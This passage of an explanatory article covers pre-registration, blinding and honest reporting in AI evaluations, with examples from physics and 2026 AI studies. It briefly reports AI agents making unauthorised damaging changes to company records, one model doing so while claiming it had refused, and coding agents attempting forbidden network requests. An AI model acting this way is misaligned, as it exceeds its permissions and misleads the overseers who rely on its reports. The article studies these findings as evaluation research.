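Together they make 2,430 versions of the experiment. Vaccaro scored each on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning the model's estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all three anchor as people do, and appear to have checked that the finding is robust.

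Not all of this spread comes from arbitrary choices. Models may really anchor on some questions and not on others, and reporting all five would show this. But a researcher who wants a particular answer can exploit real differences as easily as noise. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

Her remedy is a registration template that covers the parts any AI evaluation has to lock, along with the rules for retries and refusals. Researchers also use it to report how many versions of the prompt they tried in the pilot, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Those who plan to show that a finding holds across several models must list all of them beforehand and report every one.

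A pilot history would let readers discount our team's 81.5%, because they would know it was the best of 20. They couldn't learn this from published code, which reproduces only the version the team chose to report. But nobody outside the team can check the history. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, and honest ones may lose count after a few weeks of tinkering. The other remedies are therefore meant to make looking early impossible, or at least useless.

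### A clock that only two people could read

Particle physicists often can't fix their whole analysis in advance, because they discover many of the necessary corrections while working on the data. Instead, they hide the answer from themselves, a practice called blind analysis. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, used an elaborate form of it.

Physicists at Fermilab stored muons, heavier relatives of the electron, in a magnetic ring and measured how fast their spins wobbled. The rate depends on every kind of particle that exists, including undiscovered ones. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had disagreed with theory by about 3.5 standard deviations (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*). Many of the people analysing the Fermilab data must have had a preference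 about whether the disagreement would survive.

The physicists measured a frequency by counting wobbles and dividing by time, so they hid the exact clock speed from themselves. The detectors' electronics ran on a master clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz. In March 2018, two Fermilab scientists outside the collaboration set it to a frequency that only they knew, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* Aguillard and colleagues give the range for the last three years of data as 39.997 to 39.999 MHz, which means the clock was slow by 25 to 75 parts per million. The disagreement with theory was only 2.4 parts per million, so analysts could refit the data as often as they liked without learning whether a correction had moved the result toward theory or away from it. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports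 that the clock's crate was locked to the collaboration and that Fermilab scientists from outside the experiment checked it weekly.

The analysis groups all worked with the same secret clock, so it could not stop them from nudging their results toward one another. Each group therefore added a second shift in software. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes how a group chose a phrase, which a program turned into a hidden random shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction. The same phrase always produced the same shift, so a group could compare its own successive fits but not its result with anyone else's.

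The physicists removed the shifts in stages. When every group had finished its analysis and estimated its errors, all of them switched to one common software shift and compared results. They removed that shift and the clock shift only after deciding to publish. Every member of the collaboration had to agree that the analysis was ready, so anyone with doubts had a veto, but only until the answer was known.

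On 24 July 2023, members of the collaboration met at the University of Liverpool to unblind their second set of results. James Mott, who read out the numbers, told Physics Magazine that blinding was the right thing to do but nerve-wracking, because "There is only one way it goes right". The new value agreed with the earlier one. The collaboration held its last unblinding meeting on 20 May 2025 (slides by Lusiani, 2025). The final result has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, and the clock's secret error was at least 190 times as large as that uncertainty.

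Other teams have found simpler ways to hide their answers. At Brookhaven, the result depended on two frequencies, and *Muon g-2* reports that nobody was allowed to work on both. In Japan, a team measuring related atoms shifts its microwave frequency by a random amount, encrypts that number, and leaves it with someone outside the collaboration until the analysis is complete, according to *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025).

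Unlike a registered plan, blinding lets people change their analysis as often as they like. It prevents only the mistakes people make because they like the result. An AI team comparing two programs could have an outsider remove the programs' names before anyone marks the answers or decides which questions to drop. Blinding the official run isn't enough, though, because a team that has the programs and the questions can run the whole comparison privately. The muon physicists had no such option, since they couldn't quickly build a second ring and read its clock.

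### How a test set leaks

Machine-learning researchers usually protect a test by holding out data, which means they build a system on one set of examples and measure it on a separate set. The first measurement is fair, but later ones become less fair if the researchers use the scores to decide what to change, even if they never see the answers.

As an extreme case, suppose a website holds the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions and returns only a score for each submission. Someone who hasn't read the questions submits random guesses, then reverses every guess if the score is below 50%. The resulting sets of answers average about 51.8% correct. If the person makes 101 sets this way and takes the majority answer to each question, they score about 64%. With 401 sets, they score about 76%. On new questions, they would still score about 50%.

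Each score gave a little information about the answers, and voting combined that information. Developers who keep every change that raises a test score and discard every one that lowers it are doing something similar, but less efficiently.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Developers never see the held-out data. They send each question, such as how accurate the latest version is, to a program that calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures are close, the program returns the training figure, which the developers could have calculated themselves. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that developers can't work out the held-out figure by finding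 exactly where the reply changes. When the budget runs out, the held-out set can no longer be used.

This works because the answers to most questions reveal almost nothing about the held-out data, and noise obscures what the rest reveal. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated labels, which no classifier could truly predict with better than 50% accuracy. When they reused an ordinary held-out set to choose variables, the measured accuracy was above 60%, but with their method it stayed near 50%.

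The method needs plenty of data and someone to keep that data private. With 500 questions, noise strong enough to protect the answers could easily hide a two-point improvement. The method can't help with a benchmark whose questions and answers are already on the internet.

### Choosing which score to publish

A test can avoid these leaks by using new questions every time. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, users ask their own questions and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. But a developer that enters several versions of a model can still choose which score to publish.

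In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version, which was different from the model that anyone could download. When LMArena added the downloadable model to the leaderboard, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its policies. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants.

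Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before the release. The Arena let a few large developers test many versions and publish only the scores they liked. The paper argued that this inflates ratings even when the variants are equally good. A simple calculation supports this. If 27 identical variants each have a rating with a standard error of 8 points, the highest-scoring one will, on average, appear about 16 points better than it is.

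LMArena replied that any developer could test privately, and that choosing the variant people like best is a sensible way to improve a product. It also argued that luck in the early votes fades once a released model collects new ones. This resolves the problem shown by the calculation about identical variants, if the published rating relies mainly on votes cast after the choice. But later votes don't help readers on the day of the announcement, when a rating gets most of its attention, or when the developer releases something other than the variant it tested. Meta could have removed both doubts by naming one downloadable version before the voting began, and LMArena could have published the number of private entries beside each score.

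### Reserved models and sealed tests

Several researchers working in 2026 kept some models or data out of reach during development and registered what they would do with them.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often AI agents that can change a company's records made damaging changes that nobody had authorised. Khurdi developed the test on four models and reserved three that the test software had never run. Under the registered rules, a reserved model would lose its reserved status if Khurdi made any repair to the software after that model had run. Without such a rule, a researcher could keep making repairs until the reserved models behaved as hoped.

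Khurdi most wanted to confirm the finding that agents do damage while claiming to have obeyed. In 12 of 16 runs, one development model, Llama 3.3 70B, made a forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. Khurdi checked this on two reserved models, which together did damage in 16 runs but declared a refusal in only one of those. A rule written beforehand required Khurdi to demote the finding, and the paper presents it as a peculiarity of one family of models.

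Another claim was that a single test run would miss more than half of the damage-prone combinations of model and task. The reserved models gave a miss rate of 57.5%, but from only five combinations, and the registered minimum was eight. Khurdi could have reached eight by adding weaker models, which do more damage, but decided not to. The registered wording was also ambiguous. Counting each combination equally gives 57.5%, but weighting them by how often damage occurred gives 49.4%, which is below the 50% threshold. Khurdi reported both figures and did not claim that the reserved models had confirmed the rate.

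All three reserved models were already available to the public, though, so readers have to trust Khurdi's statement that nobody tried them earlier.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system for cases where a language model's own knowledge conflicts with a document it has retrieved. The system beat every rival on their own benchmark. They then froze the system, wrote their hypotheses in a hashed file, and ran the test once on two outside datasets, scoring it by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the larger dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the system beat two rival methods by 12 and 26 points, but its score of −29.1 was below the −9.5 of a method that ignores the documents. On questions about housing law, with a different underlying model, it scored 2.0, while a plain version without their additions scored 11.4.

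Pham Van and Tran warned that results on their own benchmark were an upper bound, and the sealed test confirmed this. But they call the test "Lockbox v3" in their appendix, which suggests there were earlier rounds. If they revised the system after those rounds, the project had more than one test run, even though the frozen version had only one.

A declared second use can still be informative. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained models to determine from clinical trial reports whether a treatment had raised or lowered an outcome. Li registered four criteria on 1 October 2026 and tested one model. Later that day, Li filed an amendment that applied the same criteria and test questions to a second model, which had not yet made any test predictions. In the amendment, Li disclosed three choices that drew on the first results: not to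 pass hard questions to a larger model, not to use a larger base model, and what effect size to assume in the power calculation.

None of those choices fits the second model to particular test answers, and its calibration error was 0.017, well below the maximum of 0.05. The first use therefore probably did little harm. A more serious worry, which Li also raises and registration can't fix, is that the base model may have seen the public test answers in its original training.

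### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to protect studies in which a language model labels or judges data. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model to be released, which they could not have tried out beforehand because it did not exist yet. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies, and should cover what happens if the model gives too many unusable answers.

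To test whether this stops false results, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks in which they knew there was no effect. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the correct number of AI reviews was zero, and labelling at least 3% of them as AI counted as a false effect. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day has fewer calories about half the time, and choosing it in at least 53% of pairs counted as a false effect.

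Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. Some prompts were deliberately slanted, for example by describing a diet intervention as promising. Whenever a configuration gave a false effect, they checked whether the effect recurred on the next model released. The false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%).

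They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Seven configurations had produced false effects on GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, but using it didn't make the result look stronger. If the comparison starts from GPT 5.3 Chat instead, all five false effects disappear.

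Waiting for a new model would not have been enough without the registration. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one configuration, so a researcher free to search configurations could have found one. The median wait between releases is only about ten days. Thomas and colleagues also planted real effects in the diary data, and the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run on the same model did.

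### What the 53% bar lets through

The 72.7% needs a closer look because a 53% threshold is easy to reach by chance. A model that chose between the two days by coin toss would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A false effect that arose this way would disappear on the next model about 69% of the time, even if the two models were unrelated.

Thomas and colleagues published the score for every model and configuration, so readers can check whether a false effect on one model made a false effect on the next more likely.

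| Task | False effect on the next model after a false effect | False effect on the next model after no false effect |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 6 of 23 (26%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |
| Food diaries | 12 of 44 (27%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

In the diary task, picking a configuration because it had worked gave the researcher almost no advantage. Configurations that had worked failed on the next model 72.7% of the time, compared with 76% for those that had not. The 72.7% is therefore about what chance alone would produce, and it provides little evidence about whether tricks that work on one language model fail on another.

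Few of these false effects would have counted as significant in an ordinary study. Thomas and colleagues put the cutoff at 59% for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Only 2 of the 184 valid diary results reached it, both from the same model, whereas coin tosses would have produced about eight. The models' results probably varied less than coin tosses because the models all read the same diaries and judged most of them by the food. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that they could detect shifts of about three points in a sample of 100, but this meant that most of what they detected could be noise.

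This weakens the evidence from the diaries more than it weakens the protocol. P-hacking usually takes advantage of noise, and with a new model the researcher has to get lucky again. With the 59% cutoff and 11 independent configurations, a researcher who could search freely would find a false effect about 39% of the time, compared with about 4% for one who had to register a single configuration for the next model. That calculation assumes that a configuration that gives a false effect on one model is no more likely to give one on the next, which may be wrong. Five of the 12 false effects that survived in the diary task came from a single configuration, which showed the model a few worked examples first. It gave a false effect on 8 of the 17 models with valid results, so a researcher who noticed the pattern would register that configuration. When Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers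 who chose their configuration strategically, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of false effects.

The peer reviews are better evidence, because the true rate is zero, so every AI label is an error. Some of the false effects carried over to the next model. A configuration that had produced a false effect on one model was more than twice as likely to produce one on the next as a configuration that had not. But most of the false effects did not carry over, including the largest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI when it received them ten at a time, and the next model to give valid answers in each of those configurations labelled none.

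The registered run is too small to settle the question. Six of its seven false effects came from the diaries, where Grok 4.20 produced a false effect in 3 of the 11 configurations. If the earlier results had been uninformative, we would have expected one or two of the six to survive, and one did.

The protocol suits studies that use a language model as an instrument, since a newer model will usually work just as well. Our team, however, wants to know whether its own program is good enough, and would learn little from testing a different one. It can get the same protection by registering the program and its floor today, then testing the program on the questions customers ask next week.

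## How should results be reported against a registered threshold?

Suppose our team registers a floor of 80%, then tests its program on 500 questions customers asked over the following week. The program gets 390 right. A sound report starts with the registered rule, so that readers know the standard before they see the score, and puts anything the team thought of afterwards at the end.

| Part of the report | What the team writes |
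|---|---|
| Registered rule | The program passes if it answers at least 400 of the 500 questions correctly |
| Result | 390 correct, or 78.0% (95% interval 74.2% to 81.4%) |
| Verdict | Fail; the program stays out of service |
| Deviations | An outage stopped the run after 310 questions; the team resumed the next day with the same model version, before marking any answers |
| Exploratory findings | 15 of the questions the program got wrong look ambiguous. Without them it scores 80.4%. The team noticed this after seeing the results |

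Deviations are differences between the registered plan and what the team did. They come before the exploratory findings because they can change how much readers should trust the verdict. If the team also puts the 80.4% in a summary or a press release, the label has to appear there too, since many readers will read only that.

### Supported, refuted or inconclusive

The program failed, but the test has not shown that its true accuracy is below 80%, because the interval extends to 81.4%. The team can keep the program out of service and still report that the claim "this program is at least 80% accurate" is unresolved, but only if it defined a third verdict in advance, like Moon's middle band.

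Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, used a rule of this kind to test whether a rules file controls AI coding agents. A rules file is a page of instructions that programmers store with their code for agents to read. Four agents worked on small programming tasks with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of the same length. Before the main run in October 2026, Dhuri deposited nine predictions and the code for assigning the verdicts. A prediction was "supported" if the 95% interval for the effect excluded zero in the predicted direction. It was "refuted" if the whole interval lay inside a band of differences declared too small to matter. Anything else was "inconclusive", and a comparison with fewer than 20 observations got no verdict.

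One prediction was partly supported, and only for one agent. Three were inconclusive, four had too few runs, and Dhuri did not test the last because it depended on another prediction succeeding.

The main prediction was that agents would write fewer bugs with the file. Dhuri's checkers flagged 31 suspicious places in the code, all false alarms. No agent wrote any bugs of the relevant kinds, so all 56 pairs of runs were tied and the interval ran from zero to zero. Agents that make no mistakes without the file can't make fewer with it. Dhuri had foreseen this problem, and the registered rule treated an interval with no width as inconclusive. A rule that checked only whether the interval lay inside a band around zero would have given "refuted".

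Another prediction was that the file would lower the agents' scores on hidden tests of their code by no more than five percentage points. The average loss was 7.7 points, almost all of it from OpenAI's Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores each changed by less than 2.5 points. The verdict on this prediction was again inconclusive. Reporting only the verdict would hide Codex CLI's large drop, and reporting only the average would suggest that the file had hurt every agent.

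Dhuri concludes that the file served as advice and not as a control. That conclusion may well be right, but it isn't one of the nine verdicts, and Dhuri acknowledges that the registration never defined "control".

Anyone who writes such a rule should check that the planned test can reach each verdict. Four of Dhuri's predictions concerned forbidden actions, such as sending a request to a blocked address. Three agents tried five tasks for each of these, which gave 15 runs per condition. With a minimum of 20, no verdict was possible however the agents behaved. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) had a similar problem. Hickey compared coding agents told to formally verify their code with agents that were not, and registered a sign test, which counts how many comparisons go each way. Three of the four comparisons went the same way (p = 0.3125), and Hickey reported no verdict. Even four out of four would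 have given p = 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% cutoff.

The verdicts should also be mutually exclusive. Suppose the band is ten points either side of zero and the interval runs from one point to three. The prediction is supported because the interval excludes zero, but also refuted because the interval lies inside the band. Both results are informative, since together they show an effect that is too small to matter. The plan still has to specify which one determines the verdict.

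### Deciding beforehand what a failure will mean

A team is most tempted to soften its wording when it has to report a missed threshold. One remedy is to write the wording in advance. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) registered a claim for each possible outcome and what the project would do next if a test failed. The rules barred Xun from lowering a threshold, changing a statistic or adding more random runs after seeing data.

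Xun studied a small AI model that predicts what will happen if someone intervenes in an invented world. In some worlds, the correlation in the data points the opposite way from the causal effect. The model follows the correlation in these worlds, even though its internal activity contains information about the true cause. Xun wanted to know whether changing that activity could make the model use the information. All three gates in the first stage failed.

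| Question at the gate | Registered requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the effect on behaviour measurable in enough worlds? | At least 25 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Does the model represent the two kinds of evidence alike? | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 |
| Does the signal carry over to unfamiliar worlds? | Accuracy score above a set floor | 0.366 at worst, where 0.5 is chance |

In the 11 measurable worlds, one intervention restored 83% of the missing behaviour on average. Without the first gate, that figure could easily have been reported as the main result. Failing that gate made the result a fail under the registered rule, so Xun needed a separate test with its own criteria to claim that any intervention worked.

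That test passed. Xun screened 608 worlds and found 48 that qualified, above the minimum of 40. At the best location in the model, the intervention restored 89% of the behaviour on average, against a threshold of 50%. But it copied activity from a version of the same world in which the model behaved properly, which nobody could do in practice. In the final stage, Xun tried to get the same effect with a practical method. This had to reduce the model's constant pull toward the misleading answer to 0.08 or less. The lowest value Xun reached was 0.264, a failure reported in the paper's title.

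Each failure in Xun's project led to another stage, so the gates arguably didn't stop anything. A project that keeps going until something passes has given itself several chances, even if it wrote down the route. This is less of a concern here because the stages tested different questions and the last one failed, but readers should still count the stages before giving weight to the one that passed. Xun's record also relies on MD5, an older hash for which people can make two different files with the same fingerprint, so SHA-256 would have been a better choice.

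### When a departure from the plan is justified

Few studies go exactly to plan. Lakens argued in a 2024 article that a deviation can raise the severity of a test as well as lower it, and can make the conclusion more valid, so readers shouldn't treat every deviation as a fault. Lakens considers five occasions for deviating: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis, a background claim the test relies on. For example, an auxiliary hypothesis has failed if our team assumed that its scorer marks French answers correctly and the scorer doesn't.

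Dropping the 15 ambiguous questions is a deviation that makes the test less severe. If the team may discard up to 15 wrong answers, the program needs only 388 correct answers to reach 80% of the remaining 485, instead of 400 of the original 500. A program with a true accuracy of 78%, two points below the threshold, has about a 15% chance of getting at least 400 right, but about a 61% chance of getting at least 388 right.

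Other deviations make the test harder to pass. Suppose the team registered the stricter rule, under which the lower confidence bound must be above 80%, and then discovers that its 500 questions consist of 100 groups of five near-copies. The program tends to get a whole group right or wrong, so the 500 answers contain less information than the plan assumed, equivalent to about 167 independent answers if the correlation within groups is 0.5. Under the registered calculation, a program whose true accuracy is exactly 80% would pass about 17% of the time instead of 5%. Deviating from the plan to allow for the groups restores the 5% rate and raises the required score from about 83% to about 85%.

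The scorer that can't mark French is a harder case because the two considerations conflict. If the team keeps the faulty marks, it has a severe test of the wrong thing, but if it corrects them, it changes the marking after seeing the score. It should correct them. Someone who doesn't know how many correct answers the program needs should re-mark every French answer, including those the scorer accepted. The team should also publish the score under both methods. The deviation hardly matters if both scores are on the same side of the floor, but if they aren't, the report should say that the verdict depends on it.

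### Amendments and the deviations table

An amendment is a dated change appended to a registered plan, with the reason for it and a statement of what the researchers had already seen. The test is still confirmatory if they file the amendment before seeing the results it governs. Filing it afterwards keeps the record accurate but doesn't make the test confirmatory again. In both cases the original wording stays in place, because a reader who sees only the edited plan can't tell that anything changed.

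A table of deviations in the final report saves readers from comparing two long documents. It should give the cause of each deviation and its effect on the findings. The examples below come from Dhuri, who collected every deviation in one table, and from Hickey.

| Study | Planned | What happened | Cause | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuri | Codex CLI runs a registered model | It ran its default model, GPT-6.1 Sol | The command did not name a model | The largest drop in the study belongs to an unregistered model |
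| Dhuri | Gemini CLI completes the full set of tasks | It completed a reduced set | Prepaid credit ran out | Fewer pairs to compare |
| Dhuri | Some runs have no gate to block forbidden requests | At three of four boundaries, only runs with the neutral file went ungated | Error in the run script | Nobody knows whether the rules file changes behaviour there when nothing blocks the agent |
| Hickey | Agents have no access to the web | Five runs received search results | One provider's software supplied them | Hickey kept their verdicts but removed them from comparisons |

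None of these looks like an attempt to improve a result. But the error in the run script did more damage than many deliberate choices would have, because it removed the study's most important comparison.

Reports can change after publication too. Hickey's report is in its fifth version, and Hickey states which numbers changed in each version. In the fourth, Hickey corrected a meter that had missed part of the agents' work and therefore understated the cost of the method under test. Hickey also added an analysis of whether the code was correct, and disclosed having planned it after all the verdicts existed and after reading many of them. The analysis has a date and a written rule, but it is exploratory, and Hickey draws no conclusion from it about whether the method improves code.

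Hickey's abstract is candid, but its many qualifications make it hard to pick out the main finding, that the method cost more on all five components. Putting the verdict first and the corrections in a table would have served readers better.

Keshari (2026) describes the work in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* as a "confirmatory re-analysis" and declines to call its plan a pre-registration, because Keshari already knew the first results when writing it. The study compared trained agents with random play in ProcGen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels, using levels the agents had not seen. Keshari first analysed the agents on one random draw of levels, then wrote a plan that fixed the tests, margins and stopping conditions, and then analysed three draws, including the original one.

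That description is more careful than most, though "confirmatory" is generous, since the agents were the same and one of the three draws was old. The plan still constrained the report. In the game bigfish, the agents averaged 2.82, against 0.84 for random play. All six training runs beat random play, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. But the planned test, which corrected for the number of games, did not reach significance, so Keshari reported the agents as "not distinguishable" from random play. Without the plan, an author would probably have reported the interval instead.

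Keshari also asked why some agents did worse than random play when they always took their single most probable action. One possible reason was that several buttons do the same thing in some games, which can split an agent's preference among them. The check was not in the plan, so Keshari labelled it exploratory, but still wrote down the rule and how to interpret the outcome before running it. Merging the equivalent buttons did not help, and the agents stayed below random play in two of the three games.

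### An audit that had to amend itself

Registered reporting is rare in language model compression, the field that *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines. Companies and researchers often store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, then announce "negligible degradation" because its score on a standard test fell by only a fraction of a point. They need a margin to support this announcement because it is a claim of equivalence.

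Singh fixed the audit's protocol on 15 July 2026. It covered papers on compression methods, official model cards (the descriptions published with a model), and documentation from software vendors. Singh registered the phrases that would count as a claim of equivalence and collected all 17 claims that matched. Singh excluded one after a later check found that its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

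None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words, such as "matches" or "negligible". Six gave a number, but each was the measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None of the 16 released its answers question by question for the tests behind its claim. Singh does not say that any claim is false, and thinks several are very probably true. The sample is too small and too particular to give a rate for the whole field.

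Singh then asked how many of the evaluations had used enough questions to support a claim of equivalence. The answer changed three times.

| How Singh read the plan | Evaluations that were too small |
|---|---|
| Margin of 2 points for every claim | 1 of 12 |
| Each source's largest reported change as its margin | 5 |
| The same, after a ruling on one claim's metric | 4 |
| Margin of 2 points for every claim, after an amendment | 1 of 11 |

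The plan set a margin of two points, and the trouble came from the bracketed clause that followed, "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". No source stated a margin, so the clause should never have applied. Singh's analysis used the largest change each source reported as that source's margin. This makes the standard much harsher, because the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. A source that reported a half-point change would need 16 times as many questions as with a two-point margin.

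The figure of 4 was public for ten days. On 31 July Singh signed an amendment that withdrew the harsher reading and returned to the uniform margin. Singh had adopted that reading after the first calculation gave 1, so the error favoured a paper about weak evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether that influenced the choice. But the amendment cut the paper's headline figure from 4 to 1, and the order of the calculations is on record. The finding that none of 16 sources stated a margin does not depend on the reading.

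Singh could have caught the ambiguity by trying the plan on a few invented sources before registering it. With an invented source that had no margin, Singh would have had to decide what the clause meant while no result depended on the decision.

Singh made another correction after seeing results, but it was less troubling because it only enforced a rule already in the plan and left the audit's main verdicts unchanged. Alongside the audit, Singh had compared compressed and original models question by question in public test records. A spot check recalculated ten of these comparisons and found the arithmetic right in all 262 fields, but it also showed that the software had silently dropped many other comparisons. Restoring them enlarged the set by 44%.

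### What two matching scores can hide

A small change in score is poor evidence that a compressed model is equivalent to the original. Compression causes a model to lose some correct answers and gain others, and these changes cancel in the total. Across 1,707 comparisons in the public records, the typical share of questions that changed, which Singh calls churn, was 12%, while the typical change in score was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Reporting that accuracy was unchanged would be truthful, but it would leave out the changes to about a third of the answers.

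Most of the comparisons would get the verdict "inconclusive". They showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within two points in 69% of cases for older models compressed by volunteers and 78% for newer models compressed by one company. Singh's counts also imply that 11 comparisons showed both, so the verdicts do overlap in practice.

The scoring method can affect measured accuracy more than compression does. In a small exploratory study, Singh rescored one uncompressed model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the software that extracts the final answer from each response. Accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566, a larger change than any effect of compression in the paper. This is only one model on one test, but the same responses would have failed a 50% accuracy threshold with the first extractor and passed it with the second.

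Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to the original should report five things:

1. the margin, declared before the test;
2. an equivalence test at that margin, pairing the two models' answers to each question;
3. churn, beside the change in score;
4. the number of questions used and the number needed;
5. the answers to every question.

Singh applies this to two methods of compressing the same model, tested on 1,000 GSM8K problems. An ordinary report would give their scores, 74.28% and 73.70%, and the difference of 0.58 points. The fuller report also includes how often the methods disagreed (17.66% of problems), the margin (two points), the 95% interval for the difference (−2.24 to +1.34), and the number of problems the comparison needed (2,730). Using a different random sample of text to tune the compression changed which method scored higher, both here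 and in four of seven similar comparisons.

The example does not meet its own standard because it gives no verdict from the equivalence test in the second line. Its figure of 2,730 problems is also too low. Singh's formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,800 problems. This strengthens Singh's conclusion that 1,000 were not enough, but it also means the audit's standard was too lenient when only one evaluation was found to be too small.

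The fifth line is probably the most valuable, because a reader who has every answer can apply a different margin, calculate the churn and check the scoring, even if the author did none of this. The fourth line can take the most work. For MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, Singh's formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of two points and 8,656 for a margin of one.

### A protocol for evaluators

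Singh's standard covers one kind of claim, but Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a procedure for AI evaluations in general, from a company testing a customer-service bot to a regulator testing a leading model. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan, and then register before most of the work begins. When they report, they document and justify every deviation from the plan.

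Carro and colleagues particularly want to help small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations. They favor registration partly because writing out a plan exposes problems before anyone has paid for the test. They are also concerned about incentives, because a company can report only the tests on which its model does well, or compare it only with weaker rivals. Leading developers explain little about why they chose the tests they report in the documents they publish with their models. Carro and colleagues doubt that forms completed after the evaluation can fix this, because a team can use one to make a questionable evaluation look respectable.

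Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone" and let evaluators return to an earlier stage at any time. This is realistic because a first round of testing often shows that the original question was the wrong one. But it also means that if our team gets 78%, goes back to stage one, and decides that its real goal was accuracy on billing questions, it can set a new threshold while still following the protocol. The team can avoid this problem by reporting the failed round in full and testing the new goal on new questions. Carro and colleagues' six worked cases show that the protocol can fit very different projects, but not whether it makes their results more reliable.

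### What evaluators will accept

Evaluators have not agreed on how much of this to require. In 2025, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met with researchers and companies in San Diego to work toward a consensus on good practice and identify open questions, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute.

A broader attempt to find out what practitioners want began with a review of published evaluation practices, which appears as an appendix to *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Its findings went to experts in a Delphi survey, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The paper warns that the review relied on subjective judgment and may favour highly cited work over newer practices, so a recent idea such as registering AI evaluations could have started at a disadvantage.

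This seems to be the same exercise as Evals-Consensus, which the newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as "functionally a pre-registered protocol" for consulting people in research, industry and government. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that Evals-Consensus has published its first guidance, with a supporting statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results. It is easier to agree on such general recommendations than on requiring teams to register a threshold and publish their failures.

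The objection about burden is serious. The February newsletter also summarises an article in *Science* by experts from the European Union's AI Office and other institutions, who propose that evaluators check whether an evaluation is suitable and necessary for its purpose, then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. By that standard, some parts of a registered report are much easier to justify than others. Our team can write down a floor, a verdict rule and a list of deviations in an afternoon. Collecting several thousand more questions to settle a one-point difference could take months, and for a program that answers routine queries, the team could reasonably report "inconclusive" instead.

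## Does pre-registration work in practice?

If registration prevents false positives, registered studies should report success less often than unregistered ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, increasing the false-positive rate from 5% to 30% raises the share of successful tests from about 12.5% to as much as 37%. Most studies of whether registration works have therefore compared success rates. This measure is crude because success rates also fall when researchers test less likely ideas or use samples that are too small.

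### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

One of the largest gaps between registered and unregistered trials comes from heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results.

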